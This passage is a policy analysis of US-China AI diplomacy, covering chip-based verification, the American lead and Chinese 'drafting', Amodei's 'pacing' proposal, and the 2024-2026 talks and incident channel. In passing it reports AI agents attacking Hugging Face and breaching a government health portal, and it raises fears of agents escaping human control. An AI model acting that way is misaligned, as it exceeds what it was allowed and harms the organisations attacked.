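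Inspections would also force a severe trade-off between transparency and security. The computers an inspector needs to examine hold the model's weights, the developer's research methods and its customers' data, and some may do military or intelligence work. American companies would not welcome Chinese inspectors, and Beijing would be especially wary if, as Coe and Vaynman think, closed societies have more to lose from inspection.

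The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 shows how negotiators can ease this problem. The United States first proposed inspections at any time and in any place, then realised that it couldn't accept them itself. Verification was also difficult because one Soviet plant made both a banned missile, the SS-20, and a permitted one, the SS-25, and their first stages looked identical. American engineers designed a scanner for the factory gate that measured the second stage through the closed canister, which was enough to tell the two apart without exposing the rest of the missile. An AI agreement would need a similar check that shows whether a computation is allowed and reveals little else.

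Chips are the most promising place to put such a check. They are physical objects from a handful of suppliers, and large clusters use a great deal of electricity. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, reviews 20 proposed mechanisms and rates how close each is to use. Five of them concern monitoring:

| Check | How it would work | Main weakness | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|
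| Cloud records | Providers report chips, hours, power and network use | Misses privately owned computers and work split between providers | Usable now |
| Workload classification | Software recognises AI training from patterns of power and chip use | Nobody has systematically tested it against deliberate disguise | Usable now if operators cooperate |
| Power monitoring | Meters and infrared images reveal large clusters | Can't tell AI training from, say, climate simulation | Usable now for rough detection |
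| Customer checks | Providers verify who is renting large amounts of compute | Customers can spread their work across providers or countries | Near-term |
| On-chip metering | The chip counts its own operations | Lacks working prototypes | Needs research |

The classification software identified AI training with 95 per cent accuracy in cooperative tests, but a government that wanted to cheat on a treaty would disguise its work. Cloud records and customer checks have a similar weakness, because a government can't rely on a rival's own companies to report violations. BIS's rule on remote access also relies on customer checks, but it is meant to exclude Chinese firms and gives Beijing no information about American ones.

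On-chip metering would suit a treaty better. One design scatters thousands of tiny security blocks across the chip, each of which stops working when an authorised allowance of computation runs out. Ten thousand of them would take up less than 1 per cent of an Nvidia H100. A second design uses a separate processor in a sealed enclosure to monitor everything that passes in and out of the AI chip. It is easier to protect, but it creates a single point of failure and might slow the chip down. The cheapest option is to adapt counters that H100s already contain. Ansari considers this the weakest against a determined opponent, because engineers built the counters to find faults and the chip's own control software can access them.

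None of these has to be impossible to defeat. Ansari proposes requiring that tampering be detectable, as it is with the seals and cameras the International Atomic Energy Agency uses at nuclear sites. That agrees with Coe and Vaynman's finding that monitoring only has to make cheating not worth the risk.

Time is a more serious obstacle. Ansari finds that the mechanisms a treaty would need most, including on-chip metering and cryptographic proof of how a developer trained a model, are also the least mature. According to one estimate he cites, leading chip companies would need between 18 months and four years to develop metering, and it would take another four years to spread widely enough. If work began in 2026, metering would therefore be widespread enough between about 2031 and 2034. Meanwhile, the concentration of chipmaking that makes metering feasible is declining. American export controls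 may speed that decline if they spur Chinese chipmaking, and Beijing would have to agree to put meters in Chinese chips as well.

An agreement before the 2030s would have to use cruder checks. The SALT I negotiators faced a similar problem. Satellites could see silos but couldn't count missiles, so the negotiators limited launchers instead. The nearest equivalent for AI would be a limit on the size of computing clusters, which governments can partly check from power use and satellite images. Such a limit would miss better algorithms, training spread over many small sites, and anything done with a model whose weights are already public.

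## Whether a larger American lead helps or hinders agreement

Washington has some choice about how far ahead in AI it will be if it ever negotiates limits with Beijing, because it can tighten or loosen export controls. People who want such limits disagree about how large a lead to aim for. A large lead might give the United States room to slow down and China a reason to settle, but it might also leave Washington with no reason to bargain. Some think the size of the lead matters less than whether the two governments fear the same dangers.

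### The case for a narrow gap

The argument that a small lead helps goes like this:

1. A government accepts limits on itself only if it gains more from its rival's restraint than it loses from its own.
2. A government that is sure of staying ahead gains little from its rival's restraint.
3. American leaders become less sure of staying ahead as Chinese models get closer.
4. Therefore, a smaller gap makes Washington more willing to accept limits.

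Hardly anyone seems to argue this outright for AI. The reasoning comes mostly from bargaining theory and the history of nuclear talks. Brundage and Werner (2025), in *America First Meets Safety First*, come fairly close. They think China will eventually have very powerful AI whatever Washington does, because it has the engineers and the United States can't keep computing power from it forever. They want Washington to cooperate on the risks, but they don't suggest helping China catch up. McGuire, in *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China*, considers loosening export controls so that China can catch up, but rejects the idea as a gamble on Beijing's goodwill.

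The shortage of advocates is probably partly political, since an American who wants limits on AI would hurt the cause by asking for a stronger China. There is also a serious objection to a closer race. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told ChinaTalk in February 2025 that if the two countries were evenly matched at every stage, it would be rational for both to keep advancing the technology. Anthropic has since called for democracies to build a commanding lead by 2028, partly to avoid a close race, which it considers destabilising.

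A supporter of the narrow-gap view could reply that Amodei is describing a race without an agreement. Close rivals have a lot to gain from an agreement because neither can count on winning, and the superpowers signed SALT I when they were near parity. This is fair, but it shows only that a deal would be attractive to both sides. They would still need a way to verify it, and Washington would have to prefer it to tighter controls. When Chinese models came closest to American ones in the summer of 2026, Washington mainly discussed restricting the Chinese models.

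### The case for a wide gap

McGuire's argument for a wide gap is about what would make China accept a deal. He led American AI policy towards China at the National Security Council under President Biden and is now at the Council on Foreign Relations. Writing shortly before the Trump-Xi summit of May 2026, he made four claims:

1. Beijing will refuse any meaningful limit on its progress for as long as it thinks it can catch up.
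2. Much tighter export controls could widen the American lead from eight months to eighteen or twenty-four.
3. If Beijing saw a wide and growing gap, and thought American AI threatened its security, it would want a deal that placed even modest limits on American AI.
4. It would keep to the deal because it would fear that the United States would catch it cheating and retaliate.

McGuire concludes that Washington should close the loopholes in its controls first and confine any talks to safety in the meantime. He considers the alternative of waiting for an AI version of the Cuban Missile Crisis to change minds in Beijing, but thinks this would gamble American security on a disaster.

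This argument explains why China would sign a deal but not why the United States would. A government two years ahead has less to gain from a deal, and in the simple bargaining model a strongly favoured United States rejects an equal deal. McGuire could answer that a large lead would let Washington insist on an unequal deal that required it to give up very little. But a deal that hardly restrains the leading developers wouldn't make their models much safer, and China would have a reason to leave it once its position improved.

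His fourth claim is also shaky. He says that no agreement signed under present conditions could be verified, but that superior American AI would later help the United States detect violations. He doesn't explain how it would help. By contrast, the Washington Examiner's *No to an AI armistice with China* argues that Washington might not notice if Beijing broke its word, because China dismantled much of the American spy network in the country, starting about fifteen years ago.

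Amodei's argument is about what would allow the United States to slow down. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, gives two reasons for slowing. AI systems have begun to speed up the building of their successors, a process called recursive self-improvement. In addition, a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face in July, and he worries that within six to twelve months such a swarm could take over the entire internet. He calls his remedy "pacing", which means slowing the development of frontier models without stopping it. The part of his argument that concerns China has three premises:

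1. An extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability, if developers used it well, would greatly reduce the risk that something goes seriously wrong.
2. If democracies slow down by more than their lead, Chinese projects that haven't slowed down will overtake them.
3. A Chinese lead would be a grave danger to the United States and the world.

According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, Amodei thinks democracies should make their lead as large as possible and use it to slow down safely. He supports restricting sales of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China, along with measures against theft and distillation. He also wants democracies to try to coordinate with authoritarian governments, as far as verification allows.

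In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) agrees that the United States can't simply stop while China carries on, but he thinks Amodei asserts the third premise more than he demonstrates it. He asks how a small advantage in models would turn into military domination, and how China would react if the United States gained the overwhelming advantage Amodei wants. He adds that if AI is likely to escape human control, it is odd to assume that Americans would control the AI that gave them this advantage. Amodei's best answer is that the lead would give the United States time to solve the control problem, which works only if the country slows down once it is far enough ahead.

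### What happens to Chinese AI if American labs slow down

Amodei's second premise assumes that Chinese progress is mostly independent of American progress. An analysis that ChinaTalk published on 3 December 2026 disputes this. It argues that Chinese labs benefit from following American ones, which it calls "drafting", after the way a cyclist saves energy by riding close behind another. Besides using distillation, a lab that trails by a few months can copy efficiency improvements that others have shown to work, hear about promising research, and buy specialised training data after the price has fallen. It may also benefit from theft.

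ChinaTalk estimates that the American lead is six to seven months with drafting and would be 13 to 14 months without it. It bases these estimates on Epoch AI's finding that Chinese models have trailed the American frontier by about seven months on average, and on work by the Institute for Progress (IFP). IFP estimates that the top American labs have roughly 16 times the computing power of the Chinese labs, counting what the Chinese labs rent. Judging by how capabilities have grown with compute, that advantage should produce a lead of about 13 months, but IFP estimates that distillation shortens it by about 6.5 months.

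ChinaTalk suspects that both numbers are too low. It would add two months to the present lead because American labs tend to hold back finished models for longer than Chinese labs do. It also thinks drafting shortens the lead by more than 6.5 months, since IFP counted only distillation. These changes would put the lead without drafting at more than 15 months, longer than the 13 months IFP derives from computing power. At least one of these estimates must therefore be wrong.

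The analysis then covers two ways the United States might slow down. In one, the government or the companies restrict inputs to frontier research, for instance by limiting compute or the use of AI to automate AI research. ChinaTalk expects the United States would lose a good part of its lead this way, but probably not all of it. Each step up in capability takes several times more compute than the last, so a large cut in compute sets research back less than one might expect.

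A rough calculation from IFP's figures shows how this might work. Suppose that equal compute would mean no lead, and that every doubling of the American advantage adds the same number of months. Sixteen is four doublings, so each is worth 13 / 4 = 3.25 months:

lead without drafting = 3.25 × log₂(American compute / Chinese compute)

The result depends heavily on whether drafting wins back a fixed share of that lead or a fixed number of months.

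| Compute American labs give up | Remaining advantage | Lead without drafting | If drafting recovers half | If drafting recovers 6.5 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16 to 1 | 13 months | 6.5 months | 6.5 months |
| Half | 8 to 1 | 9.8 months | 4.9 months | 3.3 months |
| Three-quarters | 4 to 1 | 6.5 months | 3.3 months | none |

A fixed share seems more realistic, because a lab that is just behind has little left to copy. The United States would then keep half its lead even after giving up three-quarters of its compute. But the relation between compute and capability is based on a period when AI did little of the research. If automated research is now speeding up American progress, as Amodei says, giving it up could shrink the American lead much more than the table suggests, especially if Chinese labs kept using it.

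In ChinaTalk's other scenario, American labs keep building at full speed but hold new models back longer for safety testing. Suppose drafting saves Chinese labs about six months and American labs delay releases by an extra six months. Chinese labs would be learning from models six months older, so the gap between the best models each country has built might barely change, or might even widen. But Chinese models could appear to be catching up with the American models on sale, so a policy that protected the American lead might alarm people in Washington.

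ChinaTalk doesn't count delaying releases as pacing, because capabilities inside the labs would grow as fast as before. That is a serious limitation, since both of Amodei's worries are about what happens inside the labs. Agents being tested carried out the Hugging Face attack, and self-improvement doesn't require a public release. Delays would do more to keep dangerous models away from criminals. ChinaTalk notes that delays and pacing can be combined. It expects either to cost American labs money, though the lost revenue wouldn't necessarily go to Chinese competitors.

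The largest uncertainty is how much drafting will continue. Estimates of its value vary widely, and good evidence is scarce. Anthropic says early evidence suggests its defences have cut the data that distillers collect by 90 to 99 per cent, while OpenAI says its testers' success rate at recovering its models' hidden reasoning fell from 54 per cent to under 1 per cent. But resellers still offer access to Claude in China through overseas proxies, and researchers have trained models to reconstruct plausible reasoning from a question, its answer and a short summary. Coding is especially hard to protect because developers can see the actions a model takes, and Chinese labs can test whether its code works.

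Stronger defences would widen the American lead, as Amodei and McGuire want. They would also make Chinese progress depend less on American progress, so an American slowdown would do less to slow China. The United States would have a larger lead to draw on, but each month of delay would shorten it by closer to a full month.

The same formula gives a rough check on McGuire's forecast. He says that in 2026 China will produce only about 2 per cent as much AI computing power as American firms. If Chinese labs had to rely on that alone, the American advantage would be 50 to 1, and the formula gives a lead of about 18 months without drafting. So his lower figure is plausible if the controls almost completely stop both drafting and Chinese labs' use of foreign compute. A lead of 24 months would require an advantage of roughly 170 to 1.

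If ChinaTalk is right that the United States could regulate AI without a deal, American limits wouldn't depend on the fourth premise, Chinese consent. Fear of China would also matter much less, because Washington would be confident in its lead when it slowed down.

Others doubt that one country can do enough. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* quotes Anthropic as saying that a meaningful slowdown or pause would require labs in several countries to take part, each able to verify that the others had stopped. This conflicts less than it seems to with ChinaTalk's claim, because Anthropic means a stop under the same conditions for everyone, while ChinaTalk means a partial slowdown that gives up some of a lead. American limits could reduce the risk from American models, which are the most capable, and provide some months of extra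 time, but they would do little about a dangerous Chinese model that arrived later.

### How large a lead is enough

Amodei wants to gain a year or two but says that democracies can't safely slow down by more than their lead, which is usually estimated at six or seven months. By that reasoning, the United States could safely gain at most about half the time he wants, even if it gave up its whole lead. A lead of eighteen to twenty-four months, McGuire's figure, would be roughly long enough.

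But that lead would take time to build. The gap in months, as Epoch AI measures it, can grow by at most one month per month. Even if Chinese progress stopped, widening the gap from eight months to eighteen would take ten months, and widening it to twenty-four would take sixteen. If Chinese developers kept going at half the American pace, those times would double to twenty and thirty-two months. Amodei fears that a swarm of agents could do enormous damage within six to twelve months of September 2026. Anyone who shares his timetable has too little time to wait for McGuire's lead before slowing down.

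Neither Amodei nor McGuire names a lead at which the United States should stop trying to pull further ahead. Qian's *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* quotes Amodei as wanting a lead "as large as possible", and McGuire uses almost the same words. Qian worries about this open-ended goal.

Some of the pressure McGuire asked for is now in place. The November 2026 rule restricts remote access, and Nvidia announced on 30 November that it had introduced technology to track the location of its chips, which makes smuggling harder. Elon Musk predicted that a Chinese model would match Anthropic's Fable in early 2027, but Mint reports that Tang Jie of Z.ai had earlier said it wouldn't take that long. If Tang's forecast fails and the gap widens instead, observers can see whether Washington becomes any more willing to slow down.

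### Whether a leader spends its lead on caution

A lead makes it safer to slow down, but it doesn't provide a motive. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Amodei says that Anthropic has many times given up revenue or "substantial chunks" of its commercial lead for its mission, though this is the company's own account. He also concedes that being ahead speeds up the whole field, even though a leading company can do more to spread good practices. *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026), from the Center for American Progress, a think tank close to the Democrats, offers some better evidence. It reports that OpenAI and Anthropic paused training on new models after their systems had hacked outside organisations, then largely restarted once they had strengthened their safeguards. Both companies accepted some delay after a scare, but neither committed to a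 formal pause.

Ma Jihua, a Chinese telecoms analyst, is more cynical. "No company will actually slow down," he said in a Global Times interview, which the Russian state outlet Sputnik relayed in *US AI Slow Down Tug-Of-War Designed to Contain China* (2026). He thinks American companies want everybody else to slow down while they keep going.

Washington has shown little interest in giving up any of the American lead to slow AI development. House Speaker Mike Johnson said in September that a moratorium would cost the country its competitive edge and that AI companies could regulate themselves. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said, "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause." His reason would apply whether the American lead was two months or twenty. The best evidence on the other side comes from cases in which a scare about the technology led a confident government to act: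 the vetting of models and the order to Anthropic in 2026, and the nuclear test ban of 1963.

China also offers an example that Bessent did not mention. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment told ChinaTalk that in 2023, the year after ChatGPT came out, Chinese companies delayed model releases for three to six months while regulators wrote rules for generative AI and processed the first approvals. So the Chinese government slowed down its own developers while they were well behind. It did this mainly to control political and social content rather than to prevent disasters, so it may be less willing to accept delays over cyberattacks or rogue agents. But a government's willingness to accept delay seems to depend more on what it fears than on whether it is ahead or behind.

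### What China wants from a deal

Chinese leaders say they want safe AI and international rules. China's 2025 action plan called for international cooperation on developing and regulating AI. At the recent launch of the World AI Cooperation Organization, which China set up, President Xi Jinping called for AI that is "secure and controllable" and always under human control. He spoke first about openness, which most observers took to mean China's open-weight models.

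A post by the state broadcaster CCTV is more revealing, and is widely read as setting out Beijing's conditions for talks. CCTV asked for a distinction between genuine security threats and "merely technological competition". It also said that if the United States wanted to discuss rules, it should first prove that they would bind American companies, and named Anthropic as a company to investigate and audit. The Center for American Progress thinks this second condition is easier to meet than it sounds. State attorneys general are already investigating OpenAI, and an Illinois law will require independent audits of frontier models from January 2028. CCTV also raised the possibility of joint testing, and perhaps regulation, of capabilities that could cause serious harm.

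Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China thinks Beijing takes AI risk seriously but won't accept that China's own progress is the problem. China's domestic worries about AI also differ from American ones. The head of China's Ministry of State Security has written about risks to political security and data, according to Sharp China's *The Limited Potential for a Pacing Deal*. The Communist Party can deal with these risks by controlling Chinese companies, without help from Washington.

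Reactions to Amodei's essay show how Chinese commentators see an offer that comes with tighter controls. According to *China Slams Anthropic CEO’s AI Slowdown Plan as “Cold War Playbook”*, a report from the cryptocurrency news site CoinGape, Global Times called his plan a Cold War playbook, and Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University linked it to commercial pressure from cheap Chinese models. The Chinese foreign ministry asked for an "open, inclusive" approach without fear-mongering. Some of this is propaganda, and Chinese companies benefit from it. But Amodei openly proposes to keep China behind, so people who aren't propagandists could also see his plan as containment.

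Michaela Dodge and Michael Hochberg offer a much more hostile reading in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would Be a Disastrous Mistake* (2026), published in the National Institute for Public Policy's journal. They say China strongly prefers international limits because it intends to cheat, knowing that American courts would make American companies comply while the Party decided what Chinese companies did. They add that China knows it is behind and would gain if everyone else slowed down while it sped up. They want Washington to refuse any such deal, deny China as much technology as it can, and develop AI as fast as possible.

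The point about enforcement is a good one, since an agreement that relied on each government to police its own companies would probably bind American firms more tightly than Chinese ones. The claim about Beijing's intentions is harder to accept as it stands, because the evidence offered for it is China's record on trade agreements and the history of German and Soviet violations, none of which concerns AI.

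Dodge and Hochberg also disagree with McGuire about how being behind affects Beijing. They think it makes China want limits, while he thinks it makes China refuse them until it loses hope of catching up. Both could be partly right if Beijing wants rules that slow the United States but not rules that stop China. The CCTV post fits that interpretation, but it would also fit a government that feared a one-sided bargain. An offer of equal inspections in both countries would be a better test than either side's speeches. If Beijing refused even limited joint testing on equal terms, the hawkish reading would be much more convincing.

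### Whether pressure would make China refuse

McGuire's strategy requires Beijing to see American AI as a profound risk to its security. Brundage and Werner agree that maximum pressure would make Beijing believe this, but they disagree with him about how it would respond. They think the belief could lead to disaster. If Chinese leaders thought that American AI threatened the Party's rule, they might cut corners on safety, bring forward plans to invade Taiwan, or merge the country's AI effort into one national champion.

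Historical precedents give some support to both views. Japan, which was behind, accepted a smaller navy in 1922, much as McGuire hopes China would settle for less. But the Soviet Union, also behind, refused American nuclear proposals in 1946 and 1964. McGuire cites Chinese military strategists who describe arms control as a "struggle" in which great powers protect their advantages, and who think that Soviet concessions contributed to the Soviet decline. Their views support his claim that China would refuse a deal now. They also make his strategy look less promising, because a government that believes this may be especially reluctant to make concessions when it is weak.

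So far, Beijing has responded to pressure mainly by trying to do without American technology. Brookings' *Are the US and China really in an AI “race”?* (2026) says Chinese policymakers have an incentive to commit further to a fully self-reliant chip supply chain, and China has turned away H200s it was allowed to buy. McGuire could reply that the controls leaked too much to make anyone in Beijing despair. If so, there is no evidence yet that despair would lead China to negotiate.

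Pressure can also be part of an offer. Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, agrees that China won't sign a pacing deal that keeps it permanently in second place. He suggests that the United States threaten to throttle trade to encourage a mutual deal. This threat gives Beijing something to gain by agreeing, if it believes the pressure would then stop. McGuire wants to keep export controls out of the talks, which would leave Washington without its most obvious concession.

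The language used about China matters too, though probably less than the policy. A 2026 letter to The Straits Times, a Singapore newspaper, titled *Anthropic CEO's China framing may spook the West out of AI cooperation*, argues that China is unlikely to negotiate after Amodei has called it authoritarian and a grave danger. The letter cites a study which found that hostile descriptions of adversaries make the public more resistant to cooperating with them against common threats, but it admits that the study was about public opinion rather than leaders' decisions.

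### The case for reassurance and shared danger

Brundage and Werner and the Center for American Progress put less weight on who is ahead. Their arguments combine into something like this:

1. AI that escapes human control, or that helps terrorists build biological weapons, would threaten both countries whichever of them led.
2. China will have powerful AI sooner or later, and export controls can only postpone it.
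3. Beijing will take more care if it doesn't think the United States plans to use AI to undermine the Party's rule.

They conclude that Washington should keep competing while it reassures Beijing and negotiates about the dangers they share. The Center for American Progress stresses that this requires mutual self-interest rather than trust. The Chinese Communist Party mainly wants to stay in power, and a rogue AI that caused chaos across China could threaten its rule. Chinese leaders probably think the most likely source of such a system is an American lab that rushes out a model under pressure from investors. If so, they have a selfish reason to want American labs to be careful.

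McGuire doesn't deny the shared interest, but he thinks Beijing cares more about falling behind than about terrorists with dangerous models, and he points out that China never went through anything like the Cuban Missile Crisis. This is the most serious objection, because both governments recognise the danger in speeches, but neither may be willing to give up an advantage to reduce it. The United States would also find it hard to reassure Beijing while tightening its export controls. Beijing might distrust American promises not to threaten the Party's rule, much as Washington distrusts Chinese promises on inspections.

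Two of the proposals avoid part of this problem. Brundage and Werner want the countries to work out how to verify commitments, probably by tracking the use of compute. They cite as a precedent the Joint Verification Experiment of 1988, in which American and Soviet scientists measured nuclear tests at each other's sites. Such an exercise can build confidence in a method before either side accepts a limit. The Center for American Progress wants both countries to publish their research on keeping AI under control, and thinks the United States might benefit from publishing even if China doesn't. If Chinese developers used the research, their models would be safer regardless of what Beijing had agreed to.

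The argument from shared danger has better historical support, since fear of nuclear weapons themselves lay behind the test ban. A shared danger also gives a leader and a follower the same reason to hold back, but they may still respond to it separately. Schaefer thinks a major security incident could change Beijing's approach to releasing open-weight models. Judging by Beijing's handling of COVID-19, she expects it would close itself off rather than tell others what had happened. Each government might then restrict its own developers without negotiating, and neither would know how long the other's restrictions would last.

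## What Washington and Beijing have agreed on AI

American and Chinese officials have discussed AI at several meetings since May 2024. They have agreed to keep talking, to tell each other about serious incidents and to keep people in charge of some military decisions. Neither government has promised the other it will restrict what its companies build.

Talks, incident channels, rules on use and limits on development bind a government to different degrees. Talks require only that officials meet. An incident channel requires more, because a government has to tell its rival about accidents it would rather keep quiet. A rule on use might forbid letting an AI system decide to fire a nuclear weapon. A limit on development, such as a cap on the size of training runs, would bind the most, because it could change which country leads in AI. Only the last two count as limits on AI.

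| Date and place | What the two sides agreed | Type of outcome | Text |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2024, Geneva | To exchange views on AI risks | Talks | Separate accounts |
| November 2024, Lima | That people will decide on the use of nuclear weapons | Rule on use | Public declaration |
| May 2026, Beijing | To hold a government dialogue on AI | Talks | Separate accounts |
| September 2026, Washington | To continue the dialogue and set up an incident channel | Talks and incident notification | Each side's written list of results |
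| November 2026, Shenzhen | That people will be involved in major military decisions | Rule on use | None, only an American official's account |

None of these steps came with inspections or any other announced way of checking compliance.

### Geneva and Lima

The United States and China held their first official talks on AI in Geneva on 14 May 2024, as President Biden and President Xi Jinping had agreed at a summit the previous November. 24 Chasa's *Радио Китай*, a Bulgarian report based on Chinese state radio, calls the exchange professional and constructive. China said it was ready to work with the United States and others on global rules, and objected to American restrictions on its AI industry. The United States complained about misuse of AI, including by China. The two governments issued no joint statement.

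The brief Lima statement of 16 November 2024 set a limit on AI. In it, Biden and Xi agreed that people, not AI, would decide whether to use nuclear weapons. According to the news outlet GZERO Media, China had until then resisted saying so in public and had reportedly been reluctant for months to hold nuclear talks. The promise required almost no change from Washington, because a Biden national security memorandum had prohibited using AI to get around the procedures for launching nuclear weapons a month earlier.

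Fear of losing the AI lead explains neither step. The Lima meeting took place two months before DeepSeek's R1 alarmed Washington. Fear about safety is a much better explanation, because a nuclear war started by a faulty machine would be a disaster for both countries, whichever had the better models. Biden probably also wanted something to show for his last meeting with Xi as president.

### The Beijing summit of May 2026

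Little more happened for eighteen months, until Trump visited Beijing in mid-May 2026 and the two leaders agreed that their governments would hold a dialogue on AI. Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026) reports that the Chinese foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said the two countries, as leading AI powers, needed to promote the technology's development and improve its governance for the good of the whole world.

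Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had described a narrower purpose to CNBC. He said the two sides would set up a "protocol", above all to keep powerful models away from non-state actors, according to TAG24's *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance*. Anthropic had recently withheld its Mythos model from the public because hackers might exploit it. Terrorists or criminals with a model like that would threaten both countries, so the two governments could discuss the problem without either making a concession.

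Trade and the wish for a successful visit also mattered. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) presents the summit as a set of historic deals for American workers, farmers and industry. Chinese leaders also had reasons to keep relations calm. CSIS's *Unpacking President Trump’s Visit to China* (2026) judges that Beijing, facing economic trouble at home, wanted to prevent new American tariffs and export controls.

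Politicians in Washington mostly cited competition as a reason to be careful about talks with Beijing. In Semafor's *Debatable*, the Democratic senator Richard Blumenthal says that a dialogue would probably lead to theft of intellectual property, while the Republican James Lankford wants the two countries to agree on some boundaries. Bessent called the United States the undisputed leader in AI, which suggests he wasn't negotiating out of fear that China would overtake it, although he would have had good reason to hide such a fear from the Chinese.

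### The incident channel

In September the two governments went beyond talks for the first time under Trump. Their trade teams met in New York and Washington from 20 to 23 September, just before Xi met Trump at the White House. Global Times' *China, US agree to convene the next AI dialogue* reports, citing China's Commerce Ministry, that Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng, who lead the trade talks, set up an AI dialogue within those talks and held its first session. They agreed to hold the next session by the end of November and to create a channel for communicating about AI incidents.

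The White House listed the same results but used different language. Its fact sheet, quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), refers to a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and says Trump and Xi agreed to use that term instead of AI. China's eight-point list of results still used "AI". According to World Journal's *中美11月將針對AI對話 央視旗下媒體提出3方向*, the Chinese foreign ministry said only that it valued and respected the American term. The difference is harmless in itself, but it shows how much two written accounts of one agreement can differ.

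Neither government has explained what it would have to report. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) noted at the time that it was unclear which incidents would warrant using the channel or what each side would tell the other. Experts interviewed by VOA had some suggestions. Paul Triolo thought an autonomous agent breaking into websites in either country would be a likely trigger. Kyle Chan expected the two sides to concentrate on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shut down a hospital. Melanie Sisson of Brookings distinguished accidents during AI research from deliberate attacks, and said that anything affecting the command of nuclear weapons should quickly reach both leaders.

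Triolo also pointed out that each government would first need a domestic system that made large AI companies report serious incidents. Washington can't tell Beijing about an incident that OpenAI or Anthropic hasn't reported to it. A working channel could therefore lead to some regulation of American companies, even though Washington hasn't promised Beijing any.

Some people in Beijing want firm rules for the channel. Yuyuan Tantian's *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, a post from a social media account linked to the state broadcaster CCTV, calls for reporting deadlines, a way to deal with a side that fails to report, and shared definitions of a major risk and a serious loss of control. But in mid-November The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* still described the channel as something the two sides had agreed in principle to explore. Until they agree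 on what to report, the channel will bind them little more than talks do.

Washington was interested in a channel mainly because of fears about AI safety. Nearly 700 agents built with OpenAI's models had broken into Hugging Face in July, and Australia later said an OpenAI agent had breached a government health portal. Bessent said future sessions might cover agents that nobody can control and the spread of cyber and biological weapons capabilities to non-state actors, according to Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*. Fear of Chinese competition could also have played a part so soon after Kimi K3's release, but neither Bessent nor Trump is reported to have given that as a reason.

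Trump used competition as a reason to refuse limits. Before meeting Xi, he posted that he wanted to leave super intelligence "exactly where it is" and that "Our guardrail is the DOJ!" (the Department of Justice). In *Xi, in lavish Trump summit, urges ‘human control’ over AI* (2026), the Los Angeles Times interpreted this as a refusal to negotiate limits on development. After the talks, according to Al Bayan's *واشنطن وبكين تتعاونان لمعالجة الحوادث المتعلقة بالذكاء الاصطناعي*, he told reporters that the Chinese wanted to stop American progress because the United States was far ahead. In the same remarks, he said both that they had discussed the subject at length and that they hadn't spent much time on it.

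The Trump administration was meanwhile negotiating the AI safety channel with China, as Roytburg (2026) reports in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*. The Los Angeles Times describes Trump's team as divided over regulation, with Bessent favouring modest, voluntary guardrails. The September agreement probably owed more to Bessent's worries than to the president's. It also suited both leaders to have something to announce. The summit produced no major breakthroughs, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). Aalok Mehta of the Center for Strategic and International Studies had predicted that a hotline was the most likely result.

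### Whether the dialogue met again in November

Bessent laid out his hopes for the next session on 10 November. He expected the two sides to exchange good practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping people in charge of the technology, and he wanted the dialogue to prevent misunderstandings, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Exchanging methods would not commit either side to using them, but if American and Chinese developers came to run similar tests before release, a common rule would be easier to write later.

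The Taiwanese news site UDN reported in *中美人工智慧對話 登場* that the two governments had confirmed 27 November as the date. It is unclear whether the session took place. The understanding on military AI can't have come from it, because Trump and Xi had met in Shenzhen eight days before it was due.

### What Trump and Xi agreed in Shenzhen

Trump and Xi met for about an hour on 19 November, during the summit of the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation forum (APEC). The next day Bessent told CNBC that they had reached an understanding on military AI. He described it in three ways, which Frudd (2026), in *Bessent*, quotes:

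- People should always be involved in any military decision that AI makes.
- AI should not be autonomous in major military actions.
- Neither country should launch a major military operation without a person being involved.

The first version would be demanding because, taken literally, it would require a person to take part each time an armed drone picked a target. The third would require hardly any change, since presidents and generals already order major operations. It would allow machines to choose every target once a commander had ordered an attack. The second falls between them, and how strict it would be depends on what "major" means and how much a person has to do to count as involved.

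No written statement from the talks mentions the understanding, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. Xinhua's official Chinese account, *习近平会见美国总统特朗普* (杨 and 王, 2026), is more general and doesn't mention weapons or military decisions. In that account, Xi said the two countries should communicate and coordinate more closely to prevent AI safety risks and ensure that AI always stays under human control. Trump named super intelligence, along with farm products and energy, as an area for more cooperation.

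The Shenzhen understanding covers more than the Lima statement but has a weaker basis. At Lima, both countries publicly accepted one clear rule about one kind of weapon. The public knows of the much wider Shenzhen promise only through an American official's summary, and Beijing could later deny having made it without contradicting anything it has published. If Bessent described the conversation accurately, the understanding is a political commitment about how the two armed forces use AI, and therefore a limit, though a very soft one.

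The promise may change little, judging by American military plans. On 30 September Secretary of War Pete Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command to expand the use of AI and drones. Senator Mark Kelly introduced two bills in June to protect human judgment and accountability in military AI, but neither has passed. The Chinese armed forces also want to use AI to make decisions faster than an enemy can, according to Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council. He supports the understanding but told VOA that commanders under pressure may come to rely on a machine's advice unless both sides define which decisions people must make. All three of Bessent's versions would allow a person to approve whatever the system recommends.

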